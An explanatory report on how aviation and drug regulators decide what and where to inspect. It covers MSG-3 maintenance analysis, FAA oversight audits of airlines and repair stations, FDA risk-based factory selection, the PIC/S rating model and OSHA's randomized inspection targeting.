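Before a new airliner enters service, its manufacturer, the airlines and the regulators agree on a first maintenance schedule. They use a decision procedure called MSG-3, named after the Maintenance Steering Group that devised it. For each important part, engineers list what the part does, how it could fail and what would follow. The analysis depends mainly on whether the crew would notice the failure in their normal work, according to the training company Sassofia (2026). Engineers call the failure evident if the crew would notice it and hidden if they would not. They then ask whether it affects safety, flight operations or only cost. The *RAM Commander User Manual*, a guide to reliability software, lists the five resulting MSG-3 categories, numbered 5 to 9.

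| Category | Invented example |
|---|---|
| 5. Evident, safety | A flight control jams |
| 6. Evident, operational | The weather radar stops working, so the flight can't leave in a storm |
| 7. Evident, economic | A reading light goes out |
| 8. Hidden, safety | A standby hydraulic pump won't start |
| 9. Hidden, economic | The backup fan for a galley fridge seizes |

The standby pump runs only if the main pump stops. If it seizes, the crew see no warning and the flight carries on as usual, so the failure is hidden. The engineers therefore ask what would happen if the main pump failed as well. On this aircraft the pilots would lose some of their control over it, which puts the failure in category 8. The engineers then consider possible tasks, roughly in this order:

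1. lubricate or service the pump;
2. run it to see whether it still works;
3. inspect or measure it for signs of deterioration;
4. overhaul it at a fixed age;
5. replace it at a fixed age.

For a safety category, they consider every task on the list and may combine them. If no task or combination reduces the risk enough, the manufacturer has to redesign the part. For an economic category, they may leave the part alone until it breaks.

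Here the engineers choose to have a mechanic run the pump at regular intervals. On average, a failure will have lasted half an interval by the time the mechanic finds it, so for a pump that rarely fails

$$\text{share of time out of action} \approx \frac{\text{interval between checks}}{2 \times \text{average time to failure}}$$

If the standby pump fails once in 100,000 flight hours and a mechanic tests it every 1,000, it is out of action about 0.5% of the time. If the main pump fails independently once in 10,000 hours, the aircraft will lose both about once in 2 million hours. If the mechanic tested the standby pump every 10,000 hours instead, the aircraft would lose both about once in 200,000 hours, and nobody on board would notice the higher risk until both pumps had failed.

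### Why age is a poor guide

Airlines once overhauled most parts at fixed ages because they assumed that parts wear out. Nowlan and Heap (1978), two United Airlines engineers, overturned that assumption by studying how the chance of failure changed as parts aged. They reported their findings in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, written for the US Department of Defense. According to Reliamag's *The Six Failure Patterns*, 89% of the items they analysed never reached an age at which failure became markedly more likely. Only 4% followed the textbook "bathtub curve", with many early failures, then a long period with few, then wear-out.

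The largest group, 68%, was most likely to fail soon after installation, according to Accendo Reliability's *How To Manage Each Failure Pattern With An Effective Maintenance Strategy*. Replacing such a part on a schedule swaps one that has survived its riskiest period for one that hasn't. WBDG, a guide for building engineers, quotes Nowlan and Heap's conclusion that a policy based only on a maximum age would have "little or no effect on the failure rate".

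The percentages come from one airline's equipment half a century ago. They count types of part, so they don't give the share of failures that age causes. Some parts, such as tyres and brakes, do wear out, but the findings explain why MSG-3 has engineers consider inspecting a part for deterioration before they schedule an overhaul.

### A second qualified person

A mechanic can follow the right schedule and still do the job badly, so for the most critical tasks, US regulations require someone other than the person who did the work to check it. These tasks are called required inspection items. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Needs To Improve Risk Assessment Processes for Its Air Transportation Oversight* (2010) defines them as tasks that could endanger the flight if done wrongly or with the wrong parts. Reconnecting a flight control is a typical example.

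If mechanics make a serious mistake in one such job in 1,000, and the second person misses one mistake in ten, one job in 10,000 will still have a serious mistake when the aircraft leaves the hangar. That figure holds only if the two people make errors independently. If the maintenance manual is wrong, both may follow it, and the second check will not catch the mistake.

### How the FAA scores an airline

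In October 1998, the FAA introduced the Air Transportation Oversight System (ATOS) at the ten airlines that carried the most passengers. By the end of 2007, the FAA had extended it to the remaining large commercial carriers, nearly 100 in all. ATOS split each airline's maintenance into about 50 programmes, such as weight and balance or the upkeep of manuals. Inspectors reviewed the design of each programme every five years. They also checked whether each one worked in practice every 6, 12 or 36 months, depending on how dangerous a failure would be.

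That danger also set the programme's starting risk score, at 84, 56 or 28. Inspectors raised the score when they found problems or saw trouble coming, such as job cuts. Each quarter they ranked the inspections that were due, and managers assigned staff from the top of the list until they ran out. The 2010 audit gives the scores for one airline, including these:

| Programme | Starting score | Current score | Increase | Rank |
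|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft airworthiness | 84 | 141 | 68% | 1 |
| Weight and balance | 56 | 86 | 54% | 7 |
| Cargo handling equipment | 84 | 84 | 0% | 10 |
| Maintenance manual | 28 | 53 | 89% | 35 |

The auditors objected that a programme with no known problems outranked a manual whose risk had nearly doubled. They wanted the FAA to rank programmes by percentage increase in risk, which would have put the manual first. But a small risk can double and still be small. The auditors' method would have ranked a reporting programme whose risk score rose from 28 to 33 above required inspection items, whose score stayed at 84.

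The better criticism is that the manual's starting score of 28 is too low. Mechanics and second checkers rely on the manual throughout the airline, so its errors can spread to programmes that score 84. The FAA chose 28 because a bad manual can't by itself make an aircraft unsafe. It refused to redesign the scoring, replying that inspectors could already adjust priorities by hand.

### Late inspections and missing data

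ATOS's guidance on where to inspect helped only if inspectors did the inspections, and they were often late. At eight major airlines, inspectors missed the deadline for 207 design reviews between 2002 and 2009, and some programmes went nearly eight years without one. At those airlines and 12 smaller ones, they were late with 576 checks of whether programmes worked in practice. Seven of the eight offices overseeing the major airlines were late in reviewing how airlines trained people to check required inspection items.

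The FAA had already cut the minimum number of maintenance inspections per airline from 151 a year to 37. In 2003 a working group recommended downgrading 15 of the 25 most critical programmes without looking at their past inspection findings.

FAA officials answered that completing every scheduled inspection was neither practical nor desirable, because inspectors should spend their time on the greatest risks. That is a reasonable defence of skipping low-risk work, but it doesn't explain why inspectors also postponed programmes they had themselves marked as higher risk. In one year managers left 237 scheduled inspections unassigned, citing a lack of staff for 165 of them.

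The scores also left out useful information, because inspectors did not look for patterns in the errors that airlines reported voluntarily. When Delta and Northwest merged in 2008, the FAA offices overseeing them barely raised the risk scores, although the agency's guidance named mergers as a source of risk. Airlines with one or two aircraft produced too little data for meaningful scores. In its reply, the FAA called predicting risk "an imprecise science" and said a replacement system was due in 2013.

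### Repair stations

US airlines send much of their heavier maintenance to outside workshops called repair stations. The FAA oversees nearly 4,800 of them, and its inspectors check up to 16 areas, such as training, tools and quality control. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Continues To Face Challenges in Implementing a Risk-Based Approach* (2013) found that inspectors chose only seven of the 16 areas based on risk. They had to inspect the other nine every year where these applied, and FAA guidance didn't explain why. At foreign stations, they inspected every area every year.

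In 2010 the auditors had faulted the FAA for missing scheduled inspections, and now they faulted it for putting scheduled inspections ahead of risk. Both criticisms can be right, because an overseer that targets risk still needs some minimum coverage of every area. Otherwise it won't learn that an area with no apparent problems has deteriorated. At 20 of the 27 sampled repair stations, inspectors had not met even the three-year minimum for the areas chosen by risk.

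The risk data were also poor. Of 146 risk worksheets, 112 contained discrepancies, and 66 showed a different overall score from the one in the FAA's database. In one case, two inspectors rated the same station in the same year on a scale from 1 to 10. One gave it a 1, meaning it did not meet requirements, and the other gave it a 7, meaning it did. The auditors blamed subjective criteria for the difference. But the FAA typically assigns one inspector to a station's maintenance and another to its avionics (the aircraft's electronics), so the station may have been bad at one and adequate at the other.

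The auditors also found errors in 57 of 119 work orders, ranging from inaccurate paperwork to the use of tools with expired calibration. One inspector had found the same gap in a station's training list three years in a row, and each time had accepted the station's promise to fix it.

### The Safety Assurance System and the dispute over volume

The FAA introduced the Safety Assurance System in fiscal year 2015 to replace ATOS. Inspectors build a risk profile of each airline or repair station, using indicators such as how the company manages changes in its operations and how much experience its staff have with new technology. The local office then draws up an inspection plan. It can add inspections, change their order or move their due dates, and it records its reasons. Inspectors answer set questions on each visit, and the office reviews the risk profile to see whether the plan needs to change.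 Risk-based methods like these supplement, rather than replace, checks on whether companies follow the rules, according to *Survey of Performance-Based and Risk-Based Oversight Strategies and Methods* (Gilbert, Lamont and Bell, 2025), a study for the FAA.

*Aviation Safety* (2016), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found two gaps in the new system. The FAA had no measure of whether the system worked, a gap it addressed in 2020. The system also took no account of how much work each repair station did. GAO recommended that it include the volume of critical maintenance each airline sends to repair stations. The FAA has refused ever since, calling volume a subjective and ineffective indicator of risk. In March 2026, officials added that using volume could look like discrimination and might conflict with an executive order against anti-competitive regulation.

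Risk also depends on how many aircraft a station's mistakes reach, though the FAA is right that a busy station isn't necessarily a careless one. A station that gets 5% of 200 critical jobs wrong each year sends out ten bad repairs, while one that gets 1% of 10,000 wrong sends out 100. Deciding which jobs are critical takes judgment, but counting them is hardly more subjective than scoring a station from 1 to 10. The omission may matter less in practice. GAO found that some stations receive around 50 visits a year from the FAA offices that oversee airlines, and stations with many airline customers presumably get more of these.

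### American Airlines

In October 2015, the FAA began working with airlines to resolve most unintentional violations instead of punishing them. The airline is supposed to find the underlying cause and propose a fix. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks Effective Oversight Controls To Determine Whether American Airlines Appropriately Identifies* (2021) examined 60 such cases at American Airlines, which involved 185 violations.

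In 171 of the 185, the auditors judged that the FAA had accepted an inadequate explanation. In 50 of these, American gave no cause or just repeated what had happened. When inspectors found untagged aircraft parts on a recycling bin, the airline replied that it couldn't determine why they were there. In the other 121, it blamed human error, in one case "complacency of the Supervisor", without asking why the person had erred. American did better with a complaint that mechanics had recorded excessive pressure in hot tyres. It traced the problem to a manual that left out the fact that hot tyres may exceed the normal pressure limit.

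The headline rate of 92% is somewhat harsh. The auditors cite FAA guidance against accepting human error as a root cause, but that guidance dates from October 2020, after the sampled cases. Industry practice already discouraged accepting that explanation, however, and the 50 responses that gave no cause would fail under any standard. FAA inspectors also accepted all 394 fixes that American proposed, and closed 20 of them before the airline could have carried them out.

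The FAA examined American's safety management system, the airline's own process for finding and rating hazards, three times within about a year.

| Inspection | Inspectors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020, routine | 1 | Problems on 1 of 21 questions |
| October–December 2020, ordered by headquarters | 1 | No problems on 6 broader questions |
| October 2020–March 2021, team | 6 | Problems on 19 of 21 questions |

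The second inspection overlapped with the third and still found nothing, so a decline at American during 2020, when the pandemic led it to retire more than 150 aircraft, probably doesn't explain why their results differed. The team had more people and went beyond the wording of the checklist, and it is unclear how much each contributed to its findings. Either way, a clean report from a single inspector was poor evidence that the system worked.

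The team found that American had flown an aircraft for 877 days with an emergency evacuation slide that did not work, a hidden failure that endangers people only when they need to get out. The airline rated the risk "moderate", and the local FAA office accepted its response and closed the case. If American had classified the fault as an airworthiness problem, the rating could have risen to "serious", and a vice-president would then have had to approve the remedy.

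The FAA agreed fully with five of the auditors' seven recommendations and partly with the other two. It said it had no legal power to demand a written analysis of causes, though it could take enforcement action if an airline failed to address the causes. It proposed using an existing national programme to meet the request for team inspections. The auditors replied that the programme's teams visit only once every five years.

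### SkyWest and United

At SkyWest, a large regional airline, the FAA knew about problems and was slow to resolve them. Of the 32 issues it had worked on since 2021, it had dealt with 26 by the time auditors reviewed them, according to AVweb's *DOT Watchdog Faults FAA Oversight Of SkyWest Maintenance Practices*. The DOT Office of Inspector General reported in July 2025 that one issue, the airline's practice of returning aircraft to service remotely, without a technician on site, had gone unresolved for more than four years. Inspectors did not always recognise repeat violations, and managers had told them to use a compliance method that wasn't in FAA guidance. Behm (2026) told Congress in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* that when managers left, the FAA office lost their knowledge of open cases.

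The audit of the FAA's United Airlines office, published in February 2026, is mostly about staffing. A third of the office's posts were vacant in July 2025. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the office had four inspectors assigned to about 521 Boeing 737s and three to 53 Boeing 767s, which works out to about 130 aircraft per inspector for the 737s and 18 for the 767s. AirlineGeeks' *Watchdog Faults FAA Oversight of United’s Maintenance Practices* notes that these numbers followed the FAA's staffing rules, even though the office's managers said the 737s had the most unplanned events. The office failed to complete 8 of 22 required inspections of United's main outside maintenance providers in fiscal 2023, and 13 of 22 the next year.

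FAA policy is to postpone an inspection if nobody can travel to it. But inspectors told the auditors that managers had instructed them to inspect by video or other remote means instead (Yamat, *After United flights roll off tarmac, lose tires*, 2026). In 2024 the FAA's United office carried out about 40% of its planned on-site inspections remotely (Paddle Your Own Kanoo, *FAA Slammed in New Report That Found it Relied Upon ‘Virtual’ Inspections*, 2026). The auditors read 33 of the resulting reports, and in nearly half of them inspectors had marked at least 50% of the questions "not observable".

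Remote inspections can also distort later decisions about what to inspect. The FAA bases these decisions partly on risk models, and Behm testified that the models don't account for the extra uncertainty of a remote visit. If an inspector sees half of what she meant to check and finds one fault, a model that treats her report as complete will make the airline look about twice as safe as the evidence suggests, whereas a postponed inspection would at least have shown up as a gap.

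The FAA defended the practice as a way to keep up surveillance with limited resources. It agreed fully with five of the six recommendations and partly with the other, and promised to act on them by the end of 2026. Broderick adds in *Audit Flags Nagging FAA Maintenance Oversight Issues* that the agency had addressed most of the problems from earlier airline audits. The FAA's own review of United, which ended in October 2024, found no significant safety issues.

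### How much of the safety record does inspection explain?

Scheduled flying in the United States is very safe. American had gone nearly two decades without a fatal accident when the auditors published their findings in 2021, and the FAA, in its reply, credited its own approach with "an exemplary safety record". The agency's inspections can directly explain only part of that record. About 60 FAA inspectors oversaw American's maintenance, while the airline's roughly 9,000 mechanics and aircraft inspectors did the MSG-3 tasks and second checks. The aircraft's designers had also provided backups for the most dangerous failures.

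A clean safety record is also weak evidence that oversight is still working. If an airline makes 2 million flights a year for 20 years, and faulty maintenance causes a fatal accident once in 100 million flights, the airline has a 67% chance of having no such accident in that time. If poor oversight doubles that rate, the chance is still 45%. Like the standby pump, FAA oversight could stop working for years without anyone on board noticing.

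Three recent air disasters are not evidence of how well the FAA inspects maintenance. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided, killing 67 people. Investigators blamed systemic failures at the FAA, but those failures concerned air traffic. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 arose from the aircraft's design and certification.

The audits offer more direct evidence, but it is mixed. At two small airlines, inspectors carried out overdue checks 12 and 18 months after the previous ones and found deficiencies that the airlines had not corrected. But if nearly half of repair-station work orders contain an error and accidents remain this rare, most of those errors must be harmless or other safeguards must catch them. The audits seldom distinguish a missing signature from a fault that could bring down an aircraft.

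The airlines' own inspections probably explain much more of the record than the FAA's do. FAA inspections may still contribute a lot if airlines work more carefully because they expect a visit, but these audits don't measure that effect. Comparing airlines that receive many visits with those that receive few wouldn't reliably measure it either, because the FAA tries to send more inspectors to the airlines it already considers risky.

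## How do drug regulators choose which factories to inspect?

Since 2005, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has ranked drug factories by a risk score to choose which ones to inspect routinely. The FDA can't score factories it doesn't know about, and the score makes little difference in years when inspectors have time only for overdue factories.

### The end of the two-year rule

American law once required the FDA to inspect every domestic drug factory at least every two years. It set no interval for foreign factories, which inspectors visited mostly when a company applied to sell a new drug. In September 2004, the agency admitted it could no longer keep to the rule. According to the FDA's *Risk-Based Method for Prioritizing CGMP Inspections of Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Sites*, the number of registered sites had grown by more than 400% in 25 years, while inspections had fallen by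 more than 60%. Inspections per site had therefore fallen by more than 92%.

Until then, managers in the FDA's district offices had chosen sites based partly on what they knew of each company's record and culture. To replace this with a more systematic method, the agency asked its experts what might harm the quality of a drug, and they named more than 70 factors. It dropped many of these because it had no data on them or couldn't link the data to particular sites. It had no database on manufacturing processes, so it surveyed its staff about which processes were most likely to go out of control or let in contamination.

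By default, the pilot model added up three weighted scores:

$$\text{site score} = w_1 \times \text{product} + w_2 \times \text{process} + w_3 \times \text{facility}$$

Adding scores can rank factories differently from multiplying likelihood by consequence, which is the usual definition of risk. Suppose one factory scores 9 out of 10 for the harm a defect would do and 2 for the chance of a defect, while another scores 5 for both. The first ranks higher if the scores are added (11 against 10), but the second ranks higher if they are multiplied (25 against 18). The FDA said it was still studying how the factors might interact.

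The FDA tried the model on more than 1,500 sites and found that the scores were spread widely enough to rank the sites. This didn't show that high-scoring sites had worse problems. The pilot began in fiscal 2005 (October 2004 to September 2005), and the FDA expected to use the model to choose about half of the routine inspections and let district offices choose the rest.

In 2012 Congress replaced the two-year rule with a "risk-based schedule" for domestic and foreign factories. By 2015 the FDA was inspecting more factories abroad than at home.

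### The Site Selection Model

The FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) runs the current version, called the Site Selection Model, and describes it in a staff manual, *Understanding CDER's Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (2023). *CDER Site Selection Model*, a slide deck by Wan, an FDA supervisor, groups the factors into six parts.

| Part of the score | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Inherent product risk | Whether the drug must be sterile, how patients take it, how close a useful dose is to a harmful one |
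| Facility type | Whether the site makes drugs, only packages them or only tests them |
| Exposure | How many patients the site's products reach |
| Compliance history | Past violations at the site, and the record of its country or region |
| Time since last inspection | How long ago the last routine visit was, or whether there has been one |
| Hazard signals | Recalls and reports of defects |

Congress added the record of the country or region as a factor in a law passed in 2022, and the FDA put it in the manual in June 2023. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022) found that the FDA had already been adjusting the scores of sites in countries with high compliance rates since fiscal 2021. A country's record is most useful for a new factory that has no record of its own. However, a careful factory in a country with a poor record may get more visits than its own conduct would justify.

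Every year, a working group reviews the model's factors, weights and methods, and a steering committee decides on any changes. Analysts test how closely the factors match certain outcomes. Three outside reviewers examined the model in 2017 and found it reasonable but suggested considering a different type of mathematical model. The FDA later divided sites into 11 types instead of six, so the score could, for example, distinguish factories making sterile drugs from those making tablets. Outsiders can't check the ranking because the agency keeps the weights and each site's score secret to protect its enforcement work.

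The FDA first selects the sites it considers mandatory, regardless of their score. These are sites it has never inspected or hasn't inspected for five years. It then fills the remaining places from the top of the ranking. GAO gives the figures for fiscal 2020.

| Group | Sites |
|---|---|
| All sites on the list | About 4,200 |
| Mandatory inspections | 450 |
| Highest scores among the rest | 1,050 |
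| Left for a later year | About 2,700 |

Some of the 2,700 had higher scores than some of the 450. The FDA accepts this because it regards a site that nobody has inspected for years as a significant risk of unknown size. Factories where the last inspection led to official action leave the routine list, and enforcement staff help decide when to reinspect them. The model doesn't rank makers of inactive ingredients.

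The five-year rule takes up much of the FDA's inspection capacity. By January 2024 the list had grown to 4,743 sites, so visiting each one every five years would take about 950 inspections a year. In fiscal 2023 the FDA carried out 1,065 inspections of all kinds, including those for new drugs and those prompted by complaints. The FDA therefore had almost no room to visit risky factories more often than safe ones, unless it could use other regulators' inspections for many sites.

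### A worked example

The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of more than 50 medicines regulators, publishes a simpler method in full. Under PIC/S's *A Recommended Model for Risk-Based Inspection Planning in the GMP Environment* (2012), an inspector fills in a two-page worksheet after each visit:

1. Score the site's complexity from 1 to 3. Large sites, sterile products and processes with many critical steps score higher.
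2. Score its criticality from 1 to 3, according to how badly a halt in production would affect the supply of essential medicines.
3. Multiply the two to get the intrinsic risk. A result of 1 or 2 is low, 3 or 4 is medium, and 6 or 9 is high.
4. Grade compliance risk from the last inspection. It is low if there were no major or critical deficiencies, medium if there were one to five major ones, and high if there were more than five major ones or any critical one.
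5. Combine the two risks in a grid to get a rating of A, B or C.

| | Low intrinsic risk | Medium intrinsic risk | High intrinsic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low compliance risk** | A | A | B |
| **Medium compliance risk** | A | B | C |
| **High compliance risk** | B | C | C |

PIC/S suggests routinely inspecting factories rated A every two to three years, those rated B every one to two years, and those rated C more than once a year. Four invented factories show how this works.

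| Factory | Complexity × criticality | Major deficiencies | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only maker of an essential injected drug | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 | C |
| Painkiller tablets that many others make | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 | A |
| The same tablets, with a worse record | 1 × 1 = 1 | 6 | B |
| Sterile eye drops that many others make | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0 | A |

The first two factories have equally good records, but inspectors would likely visit the first at least twice as often. They would normally do a follow-up inspection of the third before its routine cycle restarted.

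The eye-drop factory's rating is the most surprising: contaminated drops can blind people, yet a clean inspection puts the factory in the lowest group. This happens because criticality measures the harm of running out of a product, while the harm a bad batch could do to a patient affects the score only indirectly, through complexity. A regulator worried mainly about contamination would want a separate score for that harm, as the FDA has in its product factors.

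Inspectors can change the interval if they record their reasons. They also write down what the next visit should cover, including the areas they didn't get to this time.

PIC/S sets an inspection interval for each site without accounting for how many inspectors the regulator has. Suppose a regulator oversees 100 factories and visits the 50 rated A every 30 months, the 30 rated B every 18 months and the 20 rated C every 9 months. It needs 20 + 20 + 27 = 67 inspections a year. If it has staff for only 50, the ratings don't determine which 17 to drop. The FDA ranks sites, so it can work down the list and stop when it runs out of capacity. But managers of a factory in the middle of the ranking don't know when to expect a visit.

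The PIC/S method also can't rate a factory until someone has fully inspected it, so it is little help with sites no inspector has seen.

### Factories missing from the list

In late 2007, American patients taking heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines, began having severe allergic reactions and sudden drops in blood pressure. The FDA counted 81 deaths among patients with such symptoms, though it couldn't establish how many the drug had caused. The American company Baxter had sold the suspect heparin, whose active ingredient came from a factory in Changzhou, China. That ingredient contained oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a cheap substance so similar to heparin that the standard tests didn't detect it.

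The FDA did not inspect the Changzhou factory until February 2008. It had approved the factory as a supplier without a visit because staff confused it with another factory that had a similar name. The fault lay in the FDA's site records, so no risk score would have corrected it. An earlier inspection might have missed the contaminant, which was hard to detect and probably entered the supply before the raw heparin reached the factory. But it could have revealed the factory's weak checks on its suppliers, which inspectors found in 2008.

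The same year, GAO reported that the FDA didn't know how many foreign factories it was supposed to inspect. Some factories on its list had closed. Others had never sold drugs to the United States, and some of those had registered because customers elsewhere mistook registration for FDA approval. Some factories that supplied the American market weren't on the list.

The FDA has since removed many of the false entries. In fiscal 2017 and 2018, about 40% of the inspections assigned to its China office were for factories that weren't subject to inspection. Local staff then began calling every newly registered Chinese site, and by 2019 the share had fallen below 10%.

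Unregistered factories are harder to find. A Chinese factory might sell an active ingredient to a German company, which turns it into cough medicine and ships it to the United States. The Chinese factory is supposed to register, but may not know that. If the medicine needed FDA approval, the application would name the ingredient's maker, but many over-the-counter products don't need approval. Inspectors sometimes discover such suppliers while visiting the companies that buy from them. FDA officials told GAO they believed a substantial number of factories were unregistered.

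The FDA asked Congress several years in a row for clearer powers over these suppliers. In July 2026, it proposed rules to close the loophole that keeps some foreign makers of raw drug materials hidden from the agency, according to Hagstrom and Mizell (2026) in *FDA moves to expose hidden foreign drug factories, strengthen domestic production*.

### The pandemic backlog and the eye drops

In March 2020 the FDA postponed nearly all inspections because of COVID-19. It made three foreign inspections between then and the start of October, compared with more than 600 over the same months in each of the previous two years. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) shows that the numbers recovered slowly.

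| Fiscal year | India | China | All foreign | Domestic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 305 | 167 | 977 | 694 |
| 2020 | 155 | 30 | 374 | 376 |
| 2021 | 9 | 25 | 59 | 306 |
| 2022 | 83 | 17 | 276 | 487 |
| 2023 | 212 | 90 | 621 | 444 |

The inspections that did go ahead were more likely to find serious problems, because many of them followed up a specific concern. In fiscal 2021, 30% ended in the FDA's most serious grade, up from 13% in 2019. But because the FDA made so few visits, the number of factories given that grade fell from about 220 to about 110.

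As routine visits lapsed, more factories passed the five-year limit. These mandatory sites made up 30% of planned routine inspections in fiscal 2020, 49% in 2021 and more than 80% in 2022. A shortage of inspectors who could travel caused the rise, which left few inspections to assign by risk score. In fiscal 2024 the FDA planned shorter inspections for some low-risk sites, and the share of planned inspections going to high-risk sites rose for the first time since the pandemic began.

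During this period, contaminated eye drops from a factory in southern India infected people with antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The FDA began investigating in December 2022. By May 2023, American health officials had counted 81 patients, of whom four had died and 14 had lost vision. The FDA had never inspected the factory before the outbreak. Its inspectors then found that staff had failed to follow procedures for preventing contamination, among other deficiencies.

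The drops were sold over the counter without FDA approval, so no inspection was needed before they went on sale. A shortage of inspectors is the most likely reason the FDA hadn't visited the factory. The agency made nine inspections in India in fiscal 2021 and 83 the next year, with about 500 Indian factories on its list. A low risk score can't explain the lack of a visit, because the FDA sends inspectors to new factories whatever their score.

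### Inspections without warning

FDA inspectors have nearly always arrived at American factories unannounced, but they used to give foreign factories up to 12 weeks' notice and usually relied on translators those factories supplied. Inspectors told GAO that notice made it harder to see how a factory normally ran. It also gives a dishonest company time to prepare, which was a serious concern after the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy was caught fabricating data.

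In January 2014, the FDA first tried giving Indian factories one working day's notice or less. It ended the experiment in August 2015, partly because it had never worked out how to judge the results. In March 2022 it started a better-designed pilot in India and China, which will compare about 250 inspections at no more than 72 hours' notice with about 250 announced at least eight weeks ahead. Surprise visits proved practical, although inspectors twice arrived to find another country's regulator already there, and one factory had gone out of business. Surprise visits also cost more, because the FDA sends two people for safety instead of the usual one.

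The FDA expanded unannounced inspections abroad before it had the results of its pilot. It announced the expansion in May 2025, after an executive order from President Trump, and the pilot was still only about 62% complete the following March (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official*). In *Investing in FDA’s Inspectional Enterprise*, an August 2026 article, FDA officials Miller and Zeta describe how the work of the agency's two foreign offices changed.

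| Office | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026, to about August |
|---|---|---|
| India | 47% of 139 inspections unannounced | 87% of 76 |
| China | 19% of 192 | 61% of 114 |

The China office nearly doubled its unannounced inspections, from about 36 to about 70. In India the number barely changed, from about 65 to about 66, although the second figure covers only about ten months. The unannounced share in India rose mainly because announced inspections fell from about 74 to about 10. A senior official later said the agency had conducted more unannounced drug inspections in the two countries in fiscal 2026 than the year before, according to *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

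Surprise visits very likely give a more accurate picture of a factory than announced ones, but nobody yet knows how much more they find. If announced visits become rare, the pilot may have too few of them for its comparison.

### Too few inspectors

The FDA's shortage of inspectors outlasted the pandemic. By June 2024, the agency had 51 vacancies among its drug inspectors. The shortage was worst in the foreign offices, where four of seven posts were empty in India and seven of nine in China. Between October 2021 and June 2024, the agency hired 105 people into its main pool of about 230 posts and lost the same number.

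Replacing each inspector who leaves still reduces capacity, because new inspectors need two or three years before they can work alone abroad, and experienced colleagues have to take time from their own inspections to train them. In June 2024, 36% of the inspectors in the main pool couldn't yet do foreign inspections alone.

Most of the inspectors who left took other jobs within the FDA, often for the same pay. Travel was the biggest reason they left. One inspector left home on a Thursday and spent 41 hours in transit to reach China for a Monday inspection. The FDA has raised pay and improved training, but it had no plan to reduce travel, because that would mean fewer inspections in the short run. In November 2024, GAO recommended that the agency make such a plan, since it was already missing inspection targets as experienced people left.

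The FDA agreed, but had not done so by December 2025, according to GAO's *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities*, published in February 2026. Meanwhile, the government had proposed cutting about 3,500 jobs across the FDA but had not said publicly how many it had cut. In March 2026, an official said the agency had just over 200 inspectors for human and animal drugs and hoped to add about 45 over the next year or so.

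The agency is also trying to do more with its existing staff. In April 2026 it began piloting one-day inspections, mainly of low-risk sites across several kinds of product. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA announces one-day inspection pilot for low-risk facilities* (2026) reports that most of the first 46 inspections confirmed that sites were following the rules. The agency will also use the results in its risk models, for example when a site's work differs from what it registered, according to an FDA bulletin (2026).

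### Relying on other countries' inspectors

The FDA has agreements with European regulators that let it accept their inspection reports in place of some of its own visits. It used 29 such reports in fiscal 2018 and almost 200 in 2023. FDA staff read each report and grade the factory themselves.

Some foreign inspection reports don't cover what the FDA needs. European regulators treat sunscreen and anti-cavity toothpaste as cosmetics, for example, while the FDA regulates them as drugs. Reports from countries that have no agreement with the FDA to recognize each other's inspections take more work to assess, and one the FDA received was only three pages long.

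The larger limitation is that most of the reports concern factories in Europe, while nearly 40% of the foreign factories on the FDA's list are in India and China. The agency can also accept inspections that European inspectors carry out in those countries, but it used about 30 inspections from outside Europe in fiscal 2021 and fewer than five in 2023, because European inspectors were travelling less too. Each European report frees an FDA inspector for riskier work elsewhere, but it also removes one of the easier trips from the schedule. A growing share of the remaining travel is therefore to India and China, which adds to the strain that makes inspectors leave.

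## Do risk scores find more problems than random checks?

When the FDA tested its first scoring model, it learned that the scores could rank factories, but not whether the top-ranked factories had worse problems. To find that out, a regulator has to compare the sites it targets with others, ideally chosen at random. The best comparisons come from inspections of workplaces, polluters and restaurants, and from tax audits. Targeted checks usually find or prevent more problems than random ones do. It is less certain that using a score to choose targets works better than relying on an experienced inspector. A score built on past inspections can also be wrong without anyone noticing.

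### A lottery among dangerous workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and, even with help from state agencies, can visit fewer than 1% of them. From 1999 to 2014, its largest programme of planned inspections targeted workplaces that had reported high injury rates. Each year OSHA listed about 3,500 workplaces with the highest rates two years earlier, and a second group of about 7,000 with the next highest. If a local office had too few inspectors to visit every site on its list, software randomly chose which sites they would visit.

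Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, treated this lottery as an experiment. They compared about 7,000 cases in which the lottery picked a workplace with about 9,200 in which it didn't. On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. They also estimated how many injuries OSHA would have prevented if it had made the same number of visits but used other rules to choose the workplaces. The blog post *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (Conversable Economist, 2024) quotes the paper's results.

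| Rule for choosing workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with OSHA's programme |
|---|---|
| High injury rate two years earlier, then a lottery (OSHA's rule) | 1.0 |
| Worst record over the previous four years | 1.9 |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 |
| Largest benefit from a visit, predicted by machine learning | 2.2 |

Most of the gain comes from looking at four years of injuries instead of one. A workplace that has one bad accident every 20 years can top a single year's list, although an inspector may find little there to fix. Machine learning adds much less, and part of that gain probably comes from workplace size. The models predict the number of injuries, while OSHA's list used the rate per worker. Large sites therefore get more inspections under the models, and each visit there protects more people.

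These are estimates, and OSHA has not tried the rules in the field. The 9% figure is also uncertain. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary from a foundation that supported the research, reports that the analysis the researchers had planned in advance found a 4% reduction, with a 7% probability of seeing an effect that large by chance if inspections did nothing. The two figures differ at least partly because OSHA later inspected about a quarter of the workplaces that the lottery had not selected, and the 9% figure adjusts for this.

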